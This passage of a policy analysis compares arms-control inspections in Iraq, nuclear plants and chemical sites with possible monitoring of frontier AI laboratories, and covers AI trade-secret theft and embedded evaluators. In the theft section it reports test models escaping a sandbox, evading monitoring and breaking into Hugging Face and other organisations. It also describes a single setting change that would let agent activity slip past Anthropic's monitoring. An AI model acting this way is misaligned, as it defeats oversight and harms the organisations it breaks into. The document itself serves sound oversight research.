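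The most valuable information for Iraqi spies was advance notice of inspections. After 1992, UNSCOM's surprise visits often led to sites that the Iraqis had already cleared. Phillips (2002), in *Disarming Iraq*, cites a panel of former inspectors who judged that only about six of 260 inspections had surprised Iraq. Phillips wrote for the Heritage Foundation, an American think tank, and was arguing for tougher action against Iraq, but Tucker had described the same problem in 1996. Spying was only part of the explanation. Hatt says inspectors also gave themselves away by setting out at the same times and using the same routes.

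UNSCOM was slow to respond, partly because the UN was used to sharing information openly. Eventually it created secure rooms, replaced names with call signs on the radio and restricted the circulation of inspection reports. Inspectors could also reveal useful information without meaning to. Iraq tried to work out what the inspectors knew and adjusted its declarations to admit only that. Hatt warns that even an inspector's look of surprise can help a state improve its concealment or its weapons. Phillips adds that Iraq's head of nuclear safeguards boasted of using what he had learned as an international nuclear inspector to deceive his former colleagues.

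### The new staffing and intelligence rules

The revelations made it harder for UNSCOM to return to Iraq. Russia, which already wanted Butler removed, said the revelations justified its distrust of him, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Moscow Slams UNSCOM Chief*. Hatt, who supported UNSCOM, calls the spying allegations "a great destroyer of international confidence". The revelations did not end the inspections, however. Iraq had blocked them in August 1998 and stopped the routine monitoring in October, and UNSCOM had withdrawn its staff in December, just before the bombing.

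On 30 January 1999 the Security Council set up a panel under the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim to recommend how monitoring could resume. Fourteen of its 20 members came from UNSCOM and the International Atomic Energy Agency, including Duelfer. The panel's report, Amorim (1999), recommended that the UN employ more of the inspectors directly and limit its use of staff paid by governments. It also called for independent purchasing of monitoring technology and clear rules on who maintained it. The report said governments could give intelligence to the inspectors but should receive none in return.

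The Council replaced UNSCOM that December with the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). The UN's plan for the new body adopted most of these ideas (United Nations, 2000). Most staff would be UN employees, whom the UN Charter forbids to take instructions from any government. Extra inspectors would come from a list of people UNMOVIC had trained, and would work under UN contracts. Experts paid by governments could take part only in special circumstances and with the chairman's approval. The chairman or a single office would receive intelligence, and the head of that office could share sensitive material only with people the chairman named. One of UNMOVIC's own divisions would install and maintain all its equipment.

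These rules would have made both American operations harder, but they left gaps. Governments could still help supply equipment, and a UN technician might install a relay without noticing an antenna inside it. UNMOVIC could also tell governments what kind of intelligence it wanted, and a request for pictures of one factory would reveal that the inspectors suspected it. A UN contract does not change anyone's nationality or loyalties, and Ritter might not have gone to Ekeus even if he had been under one. When inspectors returned to Baghdad, UNMOVIC's chairman, Hans Blix, said he could not rule out spies on his team, according to a Reuters report that the Institute for Public Accuracy quotes. He promised to send home any he found.

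### What the reform cost in expertise

By April 2000 about two thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left. Those still working on government contracts had to compete with outsiders for the new jobs. But the inspectors had been out of Iraq for more than a year by then, so many would probably have left anyway.

Former UNSCOM inspectors whom Phillips quotes predicted that UNMOVIC would be a "team of rookies" facing a highly practised intelligence service. Their concern was reasonable. Tucker had explained that the signs of weapons work in a factory with civilian uses are often small details, which take a trained eye and knowledge of the country's past programmes to spot, so people who had served on several inspections were especially valuable. The reform also gave Iraq's supporters an opportunity to influence hiring. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, reported that some Council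 members were pressing Blix to keep experienced arms control specialists out to placate Iraq, and that he was resisting.

Phillips also claimed that UNMOVIC would have no direct access to governments' intelligence, although UNMOVIC's plan included an office to receive it. Persuading governments to share intelligence was the harder problem. Hatt says that intelligence agencies always begrudge giving information to international bodies and may remove the useful details first. Analysts on loan could help by staying in touch with their old employers, but the employers could also use the analysts through those contacts. Hatt did not think anyone could end such ties. He advised paying the analysts from the body's own budget and assuming that their national loyalties would remain.

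UNMOVIC's inspections did not show whether the loss of experience mattered, because there was no hidden arsenal for the new inspectors to find. They inspected Iraq for less than four months before the American-led invasion of 2003 and found no stockpiles of banned weapons. The occupying forces found none either.

### How far the case applies to AI

Iraq had lost a war and accepted the inspectors under threat of force. Tucker thought no negotiated agreement could give inspectors so much access. A powerful state with frontier AI laboratories could insist on building the monitoring equipment itself, or refuse to join. The State Department spokesman James Rubin argued in 1999 that UNSCOM set no precedent, because other arms control arrangements are voluntary. But states can stay out of a voluntary arrangement if they suspect spying. Springer reports in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced'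 Monitoring Regime* that Ekeus, Butler and the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, all feared the allegations would hamper the verification of future agreements.

The target was also different, since the hidden antennas picked up signals that the Iraqi army was already sending through the air. An antenna on a nearby hill would not collect model weights, which are kept inside a guarded building. None of the reports described American agents using UNSCOM to copy an industrial process, so the case provides little evidence about how hard it would be to steal a model or a training method. A thief would need to copy a model only once, though, while an eavesdropper has to keep listening because intelligence about troops goes out of date.

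The Iraq case offers evidence of how governments behave when an inspectorate depends on them. The United States wanted Iraq disarmed and was UNSCOM's most important backer, yet its officials apparently risked discrediting the inspectors to gather intelligence that had little to do with disarmament. One exposed operation cannot show how often this happens, since successful ones may stay secret. But an AI monitoring body would also depend on rival states for staff who understand frontier training, and those states would have both commercial and military motives for spying.

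## How nuclear and chemical inspectors protect industrial secrets

Unlike UNSCOM's staff, most international inspectors work under treaties that governments joined by choice. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear plants. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical plants to check compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. Many of these plants contain technology that competitors would pay for, and some contain technology that would help a state build a bomb. Governments let inspectors in only after negotiating at length over what the inspectors could see, write down and take home.

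### Inside a centrifuge plant

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 per cent, and a bomb needs about 90 per cent. A gas centrifuge raises the proportion of uranium-235 by spinning uranium gas in a tall cylinder, so that the heavier atoms gather near the wall and the lighter ones stay nearer the middle. One machine raises it only slightly, so operators pipe many together in a cascade.

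The operator of a uranium enrichment plant can switch from reactor fuel to bomb fuel with the same centrifuges, by rearranging the pipes between cascades (groups of linked centrifuges) or by feeding the product through again. Inspectors therefore have good reason to look at the cascades, but the operator also has a good reason to keep them out. The rotor's materials, dimensions and bearings took years to develop, and a state that learned them could build a small plant in secret. An inspector who took the design home would be helping to spread the weapons that inspections are meant to stop. A body policing frontier AI would have the same difficulty with training methods.

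Inspectors could protect the design of enrichment equipment by staying outside the area that contains it. The IAEA's standard agreement lets a state ask for a separate accounting zone around a commercially sensitive step, so that inspectors measure only what enters and leaves. This would reveal missing uranium but would not catch an operator who brought in undeclared uranium, enriched it to bomb grade and took it out through an unmonitored exit.

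Disagreements, particularly over access to sensitive areas, held up a common approach to safeguards at centrifuge plants for more than a decade, as Walker recounts in *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (2017). Six countries with centrifuge programmes settled the matter in the early 1980s: the United States, Japan, Australia, and the three partners in the enrichment company Urenco (Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands). The Urenco partners also disagreed among themselves, and by late 1981 Britain and West Germany feared that the Dutch would make a separate arrangement for the plant at Almelo.

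The project's answer was a small number of unannounced visits to the cascade halls:

- Routine inspections, about once a month, take place outside the halls, where inspectors weigh uranium cylinders and measure their contents.
- Inspectors may also ask to enter the halls without warning. At a plant with a capacity of up to 1,000 tonnes of separative work a year (the industry's measure of enrichment effort), they do so between four and twelve times a year.
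- The operator must let them in within two hours. That is long enough to cover a dismantled rotor but too short to re-pipe a cascade and remove the evidence.
- Inside, an escort takes them along an agreed route. They may compare the pipes with the agreed layout, look for unexpected equipment for adding or removing uranium, check seals and take agreed radiation measurements. The IAEA later added wiping surfaces for traces of highly enriched uranium.
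- They may not open the machines or examine the parts inside.

This works because misuse would be visible in the pipes, which inspectors can check without seeing the valuable design inside the closed casing.

The visits are also more likely to catch misuse that takes a long time. Suppose twelve visits fall at random through the year, and any inspector who saw a violation would recognise it. Inspectors would catch a 30-day violation about 64 per cent of the time, but a two-day violation only 6 per cent of the time. With four visits a year, the figures fall to 29 and 2 per cent. Larger plants can produce a bomb's worth of material faster, so newer proposals add instruments that monitor the pipes continuously.

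Walker thinks the restricted visits and the three-country partnership together did more against proliferation than a deal with the Dutch alone would have. But the six countries were allies, and all already had centrifuge technology to protect. The United States and China would have to negotiate access to AI laboratories as rivals.

The IAEA's agreements with individual countries also require it to protect secrets. Under a protocol published by the UK government (2024), the agency must take every precaution to protect commercial, technological and industrial secrets.

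### Managed access at a suspected chemical weapons site

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a more demanding procedure for suspected cheating. Any member state can request a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, declared or not, as the Center for Nonproliferation Studies explains. Since the site might be a military laboratory with nothing to do with chemicals, the treaty provides for managed access, meaning inspection under negotiated limits that protect unrelated secrets.

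*Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the treaty text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets the following deadlines for an undeclared site.

| Time from the team's arrival in the country | What happens |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before | The inspected state learns which site the team will visit |
| Within 12 hours | The state starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
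| Within 24 hours | The state accepts the boundary its accuser has drawn, or proposes a wider one |
| Within 36 hours | The team reaches the boundary and starts watching the exits |
| Within 108 hours | The team gets inside |
| Up to 84 hours of inspection | The team works on the site, longer only if the state agrees |

The inspected state can therefore have five days between learning the location and letting inspectors in. While they wait, the inspectors may take air, soil and waste-water samples from a strip up to 50 metres wide around the boundary. They may also inspect departing vehicles, subject to managed access, but not people or their private cars.

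Before the inspectors go in, their hosts brief them for up to three hours and may point out sensitive equipment, documents and areas. The two sides then negotiate access place by place. The state must allow as much access as it can, but it may remove papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers and turn off displays. It may limit sample analysis to testing for chemicals on the treaty's lists or their breakdown products. It may ask the inspectors to pick a set number of buildings at random instead of entering them all. In exceptional cases, it may admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

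A state that hides something from inspectors must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it hides is irrelevant to the accusation. Suppose the accuser suspects a pesticide company of making nerve agent in a building where it also uses a secret catalyst. The manager could cover the control panel, let one inspector look in from the doorway, and allow a wipe sample that the team tests only for listed chemicals. If the manager refuses all of this, the inspectors will report how little access they had and how far that prevented them from reaching an answer.

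The inspectors must also begin with the least intrusive methods they think acceptable. They may not record clearly irrelevant information and must discard material that turns out to be irrelevant. The state sees a draft of the final report within 20 days and can ask for the removal of confidential facts unrelated to chemical weapons. The OPCW's staff make the final decision on those requests, which prevents the state from removing an accusation.

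### The inspection nobody has requested

In July 2025, OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirmed that no state had requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect. This had probably not changed by late November 2026, because governments were still requesting clarification, a milder step under the same article of the convention. OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026) refers to a joint request for clarification that France had submitted in March. The Russian state news agency Sputnik reported in *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026) that OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, said in November that some states had requested explanations over reports of chemical weapons in Sudan, and that she had offered Sudan technical help to investigate.

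A government that requests a challenge inspection risks embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing, and the accused state may demand an inspection in return. Powerful states are also hard to confront. Wasil (2024) notes in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* that the OPCW opened no official investigation after the United States concluded that Russia had used chemical weapons in Ukraine.

Nobody therefore knows how well managed access would work against a government that used the protection of legitimate secrets to hide a weapon. Practical arrangements for inspections have also lapsed. By May 2025, 51 member states had not named the airports or border posts where inspectors could enter, and 107 had not supplied information about radio frequencies for the teams.

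Inspectors can also use managed access in less hostile conditions. The same rules apply to routine inspections of many ordinary chemical plants, according to Acts Online's *Activities Not Prohibited under this Convention in accordance with Article VI*, which reproduces another part of the treaty. These inspections are a better model for protecting the secrets of an honest company than for detecting cheating by a government.

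### Control over inspectors and their files

The inspected state can also refuse individual inspectors. Under the treaty text in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *General Rules of Verification*, the OPCW sends every member the names, nationalities and qualifications of proposed inspectors. A state has 30 days after acknowledging the list to refuse anyone on it, without giving a reason. It can also object later, but the objection takes effect after 30 days, and the state cannot remove anyone from an inspection team once it has received notice of that inspection. If refusals leave too few inspectors, the director-general can take the matter to the OPCW's Executive Council, a group of member states.

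Citizens of the accusing and inspected states may not join a challenge inspection team. The accusing state can still send an observer, who may stay in touch with that state's embassy but sees only as much of the site as the host allows. This exception is awkward in a procedure designed to protect secrets, but the host knows that the observer works for the accusing state.

The host can accompany inspectors throughout and attend their interviews with staff. It may also check their equipment on arrival and refuse anything that does not match the approved description. But inspectors have diplomatic protection, so the host may not search their papers, and they may communicate with headquarters in code. These protections prevent the host from finding out what the inspectors know or whether one of them has written down a trade secret.

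The treaty's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* lets a state designate the information it supplies to the OPCW as confidential. Staff see this information only if their work requires it, and as far as possible the OPCW stores it in a form that does not identify the plant. Photographs and plans needed only for inspecting one site can be kept locked up there. Inspectors may not record unrelated information they come across by chance. A state gets at least 30 days' notice before an OPCW employee receives clearance to see confidential information about that state.

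OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave, but their duty not to disclose what they learned has no end date. OPCW (2017), the organisation's confidentiality policy, acknowledges that people can acquire information just by being present and that even their clothes can carry it. In a chemical plant, for example, dust on a sleeve might reveal what the plant makes.

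### Penalties and the Douma leak

The OPCW's director-general must investigate when there is enough evidence that someone has broken the confidentiality rules, or when any member state makes an allegation. Serving staff may face suspension and disciplinary action. Former staff may receive a written reprimand, a ban on working for the OPCW again, or a loss of financial benefits. If a serious breach has caused damage, the director-general can waive the person's legal immunity, but any prosecution would be up to a national government.

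The rules are weaker when a government is responsible. The policy requires that government to help the investigation and take legal action at home, and the director-general may raise the matter with the Executive Council. A commission of 20 people nominated by member states can mediate disputes, but its recommendations are binding only when two states have agreed to let it decide between them. The annex also states that the OPCW is not liable for breaches by its staff, so a company that lost a secret formula to a foreign government would have thorough records to support its complaint but little prospect of compensation from the OPCW.

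The best-documented breach concerned an alleged chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) concluded that two former inspectors had disclosed confidential information. One of them, whom the report calls Inspector A, asked university professors to help him write his own assessment of two gas cylinders. He gave them a USB drive that he said contained only public material. A forensic examination found files on it with the OPCW's highest classification.

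External investigators interviewed 29 people over about seven months. The two men refused to cooperate, and nobody established who had sent the assessment to the website that published it. The OPCW responded with more training, yearly staff declarations and a review of its rules.

The leak added to a dispute over whether the attack had happened. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Disputes OPCW Findings* reports that one of the inspectors, Ian Henderson, suggested at an informal UN meeting that there might not have been a chemical attack. Independent experts who examined the leaked documents concluded that the documents did not undermine the OPCW's findings.

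The disclosures involved evidence about an attack, not a company's technology, and there was no finding that either man had worked for a foreign state. But the case shows how much the system depends on staff following its rules. The files were correctly classified, and Inspector A had signed a secrecy agreement. The investigators could prove what he had disclosed because the drive still existed, but they would have had much more trouble if he had repeated something from memory.

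### Iran's accusations against the IAEA

Iran has repeatedly accused the IAEA of helping its enemies. In January 2012 a bomb killed Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan, an official at the Natanz enrichment plant, after similar attacks on other Iranian scientists. An Iranian diplomat at the UN suggested that the killers might have used information from IAEA interviews. The agency denied releasing Roshan's name.

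In September that year Iran's nuclear chief, Fereydoon Abbasi, told the agency's annual conference that an explosion had cut the power lines to the underground Fordow plant. He said inspectors had asked for an unannounced visit early the next morning, and he suggested that saboteurs might have infiltrated the agency. Inspectors who make unannounced visits will sometimes arrive just after something has gone wrong, so the suspicious timing could have been a coincidence.

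Iran renewed the charge in June 2025, when its media published what they described as captured Israeli documents showing that the IAEA had passed scientists' names to Israel. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites that month, and Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, rejected the related accusation that the agency's latest report had caused the war.

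The public evidence does not show that inspectors supplied the names. Other sources were available. The UN Security Council, for example, had named Abbasi in a public sanctions list in 2007, three years before a bomb injured him. Iran also had a motive to exaggerate, because accusations of spying gave it a reason to limit inspections. A leak is still possible, and the IAEA cannot prove that none of its thousands of present and former employees has ever leaked information.

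Some information does leak. The agency sends confidential reports on Iran to dozens of member governments, and journalists often quote them the same day. Secrecy agreements with inspectors cannot prevent this once governments have the reports.

Iran has also shown how a state can misuse its right to refuse inspectors. In September 2023 it withdrew its acceptance of several of the agency's most experienced enrichment specialists. Grossi acknowledged that the rules formally allowed this but condemned it as disproportionate. The same right would let a state keep a suspected spy out of an AI laboratory, or exclude the few inspectors who can understand the laboratory's training code.

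### How A. Q. Khan took the centrifuge

The most damaging known theft of centrifuge technology was committed by a contractor's employee, not an inspector. In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined an Amsterdam engineering firm that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner. In 1974 he spent 16 days at the Almelo site helping to translate German centrifuge designs. He left for Pakistan at the end of 1975 with design information and knowledge of the suppliers. Pakistan used both to build its enrichment programme, and Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because the summons had not been properly served.

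Khan had documents, weeks of access and colleagues who answered his questions, whereas an inspector visiting the cascade halls has an escort and sees closed casings. No comparable theft by an IAEA inspector has become public, which suggests that the limits have worked, although a successful theft might have stayed secret. Khan's case predates the Hexapartite rules, so it does not show whether they work.

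The comparison is reassuring only for AI inspectors who count chips or check cables. Some proposals for enforcing a research ban call for resident auditors who read code and interview researchers, and their access would be much more like Khan's.

### Why the biological weapons protocol failed

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but does not provide for routine inspections. From 1995, negotiators in Geneva worked on a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected violations. They copied the draft's confidentiality promises almost word for word from the chemical treaty. Inspectors would work in the least intrusive manner and request only the information they needed.

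The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would endanger biodefence work and confidential business information. American drug companies had lobbied against the proposed visits. Their concern had a stronger basis than a chemical company's, because a microbe can itself be the product. A swab that picked up a few living cells from a production tank might let a competitor grow the same microbe. AI companies have a similar worry about model weights.

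Commercial secrecy was only part of the reason. The same fermenters can make vaccines or weapons, a laboratory can have legitimate reasons to keep dangerous microbes, and a cheat can sterilise equipment before inspectors arrive. American officials therefore doubted that the visits would find much. The United States also wanted to keep its biodefence projects secret, some of which *The New York Times* revealed in September 2001. Several developing countries wanted the protocol to weaken Western export controls, which the United States and its allies opposed. The new Bush administration was sceptical of multilateral arms control. In December 2001 it proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the talks never resumed in that form.

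The United States had ratified the chemical convention, which had similar confidentiality rules, only four years earlier and with the support of its chemical industry. Companies and governments can evidently accept some risk to trade secrets when they believe the inspections will achieve something. An AI agreement would need useful checks as well as good protection for trade secrets.

### What carries over to AI laboratories

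Many of the ordinary precautions would work at a data centre. A company could escort inspectors along agreed routes, check their equipment, turn off screens, keep site plans in a locked room and review a draft report. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 of the IAEA's tools and describes an AI version of its inventories, in which companies would send a confidential list of their hardware to a central authority. Krawec rates the feasibility of this as low for now, because no such authority exists to require it.

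Other rules would need changing because software is easier to copy, move and delete than a chemical plant.

| Existing rule | Why it can work in existing inspections | Difficulty at an AI laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 108 hours before inspectors enter | Chemicals can leave traces in drains, soil and equipment | Staff can alter or delete logs within minutes |
| No searches of people leaving | A person can carry only a small part of a chemical stockpile | A pocket-sized drive can hold a model's weights |
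| No searches of inspectors' papers | The host cannot learn what the inspectors suspect | A page of notes can contain a valuable training method |
| Occasional unannounced visits | Re-piping a cascade takes time | A training run may last months, but some violations may take minutes |

A 90-day training run would coincide with at least one inspection about 97 per cent of the time with twelve random visits a year, and 68 per cent of the time with four, although an inspector would still have to recognise it. Brundage's *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* warns that some important changes to an AI system might take only hours, minutes or even seconds. An inspector who visits once a month would almost certainly miss a company switching off a safety feature for an afternoon. Brundage also wants inspectors to check that nobody smuggles weights out on thumb drives, which would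 mean searching people whom the chemical treaty lets through without a search.

Hiding sensitive items from inspectors is the protection that transfers least well to AI laboratories. A cloth over a centrifuge rotor hides the design but leaves the pipes visible. At a chemical plant, the host can log off a computer because inspectors can look for evidence in the tanks instead. At an AI laboratory, all the evidence may be on the computer, in the same code, data or weights that the company is trying to protect.

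Covers would still be useful for questions that do not involve the data, such as how many chips a building contains. For questions that do, the chemical treaty's limit on sample analysis is a better precedent. A sample may contain traces of a company's secret process, but inspectors test it only for listed chemicals. An AI company would need a similar limit on what inspectors could test its data for, and it would also need to be sure that the testing equipment could not keep a copy.

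## Theft from AI companies and the access outsiders have now

AI companies already lose secrets without any inspectors. Employees can copy documents, foreign intelligence services can break into networks, and competitors can learn from the products a company sells. During 2026 some companies also began giving independent assessors access to their internal systems. The risk a monitoring body would add depends on how much a rival state can already get in these ways.

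### The engineer who copied Google's designs

Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, joined Google in 2019. According to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. While still at Google, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, then founded his own AI company. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

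The files described the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large models. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that prosecutors said the files included chip blueprints. The charges therefore concerned training know-how and hardware designs, not model weights.

In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". He upheld the trade-secret convictions, sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison and ordered about $190,000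 in restitution. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives the fine as $2,500, but Business Today (2026) gives it as $25,000. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing and that the State Department imposed sanctions in October on five Chinese entities linked to him.

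Ding was an unskilled thief, yet he took 2,000 pages and kept his job for 19 months after he started stealing, so a trained agent could probably take more. But Ding had a company login and years of daily access, which is closer to the access of a resident auditor than to that of an inspector who visits for three days to count chips. The case is evidence of weak internal controls at one company a few years ago, but not of what the Chinese state can do, since the court did not find that the state was behind the theft.

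### Learning from a model's answers

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a strong model many questions, often through the same service that ordinary customers use, and trains its own model to give similar answers. The developer does not need the strong model's weights, but it does need chips and a reasonably capable model to start with. The answers do not directly reveal how the strong model's developers built it.

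On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict using it to build competing models.

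Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July. In a November Reuters report, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026), an unnamed American official said that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Both sides have a reason to favor their own account, because it affects how much of the progress is credited to Chinese engineers rather than to copying.

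A state that wants to distil a released model doesn't need inspectors, because it can buy access. But a safety test would let the monitoring body question an unreleased model, and a rival that obtained the full answers could train on them. This is another reason to report only a pass or a fail, as Baker and colleagues suggest, and to keep the answers inside the company.

### Defences against a determined state

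RAND's 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights* sorted attackers into five classes by the resources they could put into one operation. It defined five security levels, each of which should probably stop the corresponding class.

| Security level | Attacker it should stop | Approximate size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
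| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | A hundred people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, $1 billion |

RAND thought in 2024 that companies could not yet reach security level 5 and would need help from national security agencies to do so. This assessment is the main support for the view that a capable state can already steal what it wants.

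Since then, AI has made the scale's staff numbers a poorer guide to what an attacker can do. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from an isolated test environment, evaded monitoring and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) lists further incidents in which models from Anthropic and Meta broke into other organisations' systems during tests. A small group with similar models might manage an operation that once required a much larger team. It would not have to wait long for such models, because the best model that anyone can download is six to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, according to Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Defenders can use the same models to find their own weaknesses, so AI could end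 up favouring either attackers or defenders.

RAND's security levels concern the theft of weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the analysis to training know-how in 2026. A company could encrypt its weights and guard every network connection and still lose a training method to a spy.

### How long stolen weights keep their value

Some developers publish their models' weights. Once one of these open-weight models performs as well as a stolen model, the thief has little advantage over people who waited for the free one. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this delay by finding, for each major open-weight release, the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well on a common index.

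| Open-weight model | Days behind when its weights became public |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Other measures give similar results. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

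Someone who stole a model's weights on the day of its release would therefore stay ahead of free alternatives for roughly two to six months. Stealing an unreleased model would give the thief a longer lead. If a company used a new model privately for four months, and an open-weight model matched it three months after its release, weights stolen at the start of that private use would stay ahead for seven months. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the scores earlier with private models, so his figures could understate what a thief would gain.

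The lag is also an average over many abilities, so a state that wants a model for one purpose, such as hacking, may have to wait longer for a free equivalent. The state could also use stolen weights to improve its own models. If it ran the stolen model on its own computers, it could collect as many answers as it liked for distillation, and the developer could not cut off its access.

An agreement could make stolen weights valuable for much longer. Open-weight models catch up because their developers keep training better ones. The three-month figure comes from a period when developers are racing to do this, and many proposed agreements are meant to stop that race. If an agreement stopped new training above a certain level after one company had already passed it, nobody else could lawfully train a match for that company's model, so a stolen copy might keep its lead for as long as the agreement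 held.

### What independent assessors can see

Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested AI models by sending them questions over the internet. Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation GovAI, propose embedded assessments, in which evaluators work inside the company with roughly the same access as its own risk staff. The evaluators would test internal systems, interview employees, attend meetings and read incident reports. They might also examine partly trained versions of a model and a sample of its training tasks to find out whether training encourages deception. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to work there continuously and publish detailed reports at least quarterly.

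This access would expose much of what a rival wants to know, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge the danger. An evaluator may overhear an unrelated conversation, and employees may reveal more in an informal chat than they would in writing. The proposed precautions include company laptops, the minimum necessary permissions, logs of everything the evaluator opens, and a check on any material before it leaves the building. Evaluators would sign confidentiality agreements and might have to wait before taking a job with a competitor.

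Charnock and colleagues argue that on-site testing can be safer than remote testing, because an attacker who steals a remote evaluator's login might use it to reach the model's weights. They also think an evaluator under strict rules could pose less risk than an employee who can move directly to a competitor. Both points are reasonable for a company choosing its own evaluators.

METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, has tried this kind of access twice. In the first trial, published in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents. The employee found that changing a single setting could make the system misclassify an agent's activity, which would then probably escape monitoring. METR thought this weakness would have been very hard to notice without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Knowing about it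 would have been useful to an intruder as well as to Anthropic.

METR and another research group, Redwood Research, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report except an agreed description of the investigation's terms and scope.

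Anthropic now has a longer arrangement with METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, partly because details of its computing and training are commercially sensitive, so it shows evaluators more than it shows the public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees have company equipment and desks.

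Сизов (2026) writes in a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues working on the same risks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in a few agreed categories, including customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

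METR has also published a proposal for telling the public more about the risk that developers lose control of frontier AI, and an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in October 2026. Both the public and a rival government deciding how hard to race have good reason to want that information.

Other companies have given outsiders less access. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

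In early December the White House announced that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The commitment is voluntary, and there is no deadline for the audits.

| Arrangement | What outsiders can see | Security terms | Status in early December 2026 |
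|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and information, much as the company's risk staff do | Company laptops; redactions in agreed categories | In use |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Less than an employee, according to Mowshowitz | Individual agreements with each assessor | Agreements signed |
| Plan by Charnock and colleagues | Systems, staff, records and parts of the training process | Logged access, supervision, checks on what leaves, limits on later jobs | Proposed; METR has tried parts of it |
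| Auditors under the White House accord | No common level of access in the list of deadlines | None in the list of deadlines | Promised by 31 December |

These arrangements show that a company can admit outsiders to sensitive work and continue to operate. They provide little evidence about whether the precautions would stop a spy, because nobody has suggested that METR's staff were trying to steal anything. Most of the arrangements are also less than a year old, and a leak might take longer than that to be discovered.

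### Would a monitoring body add much?

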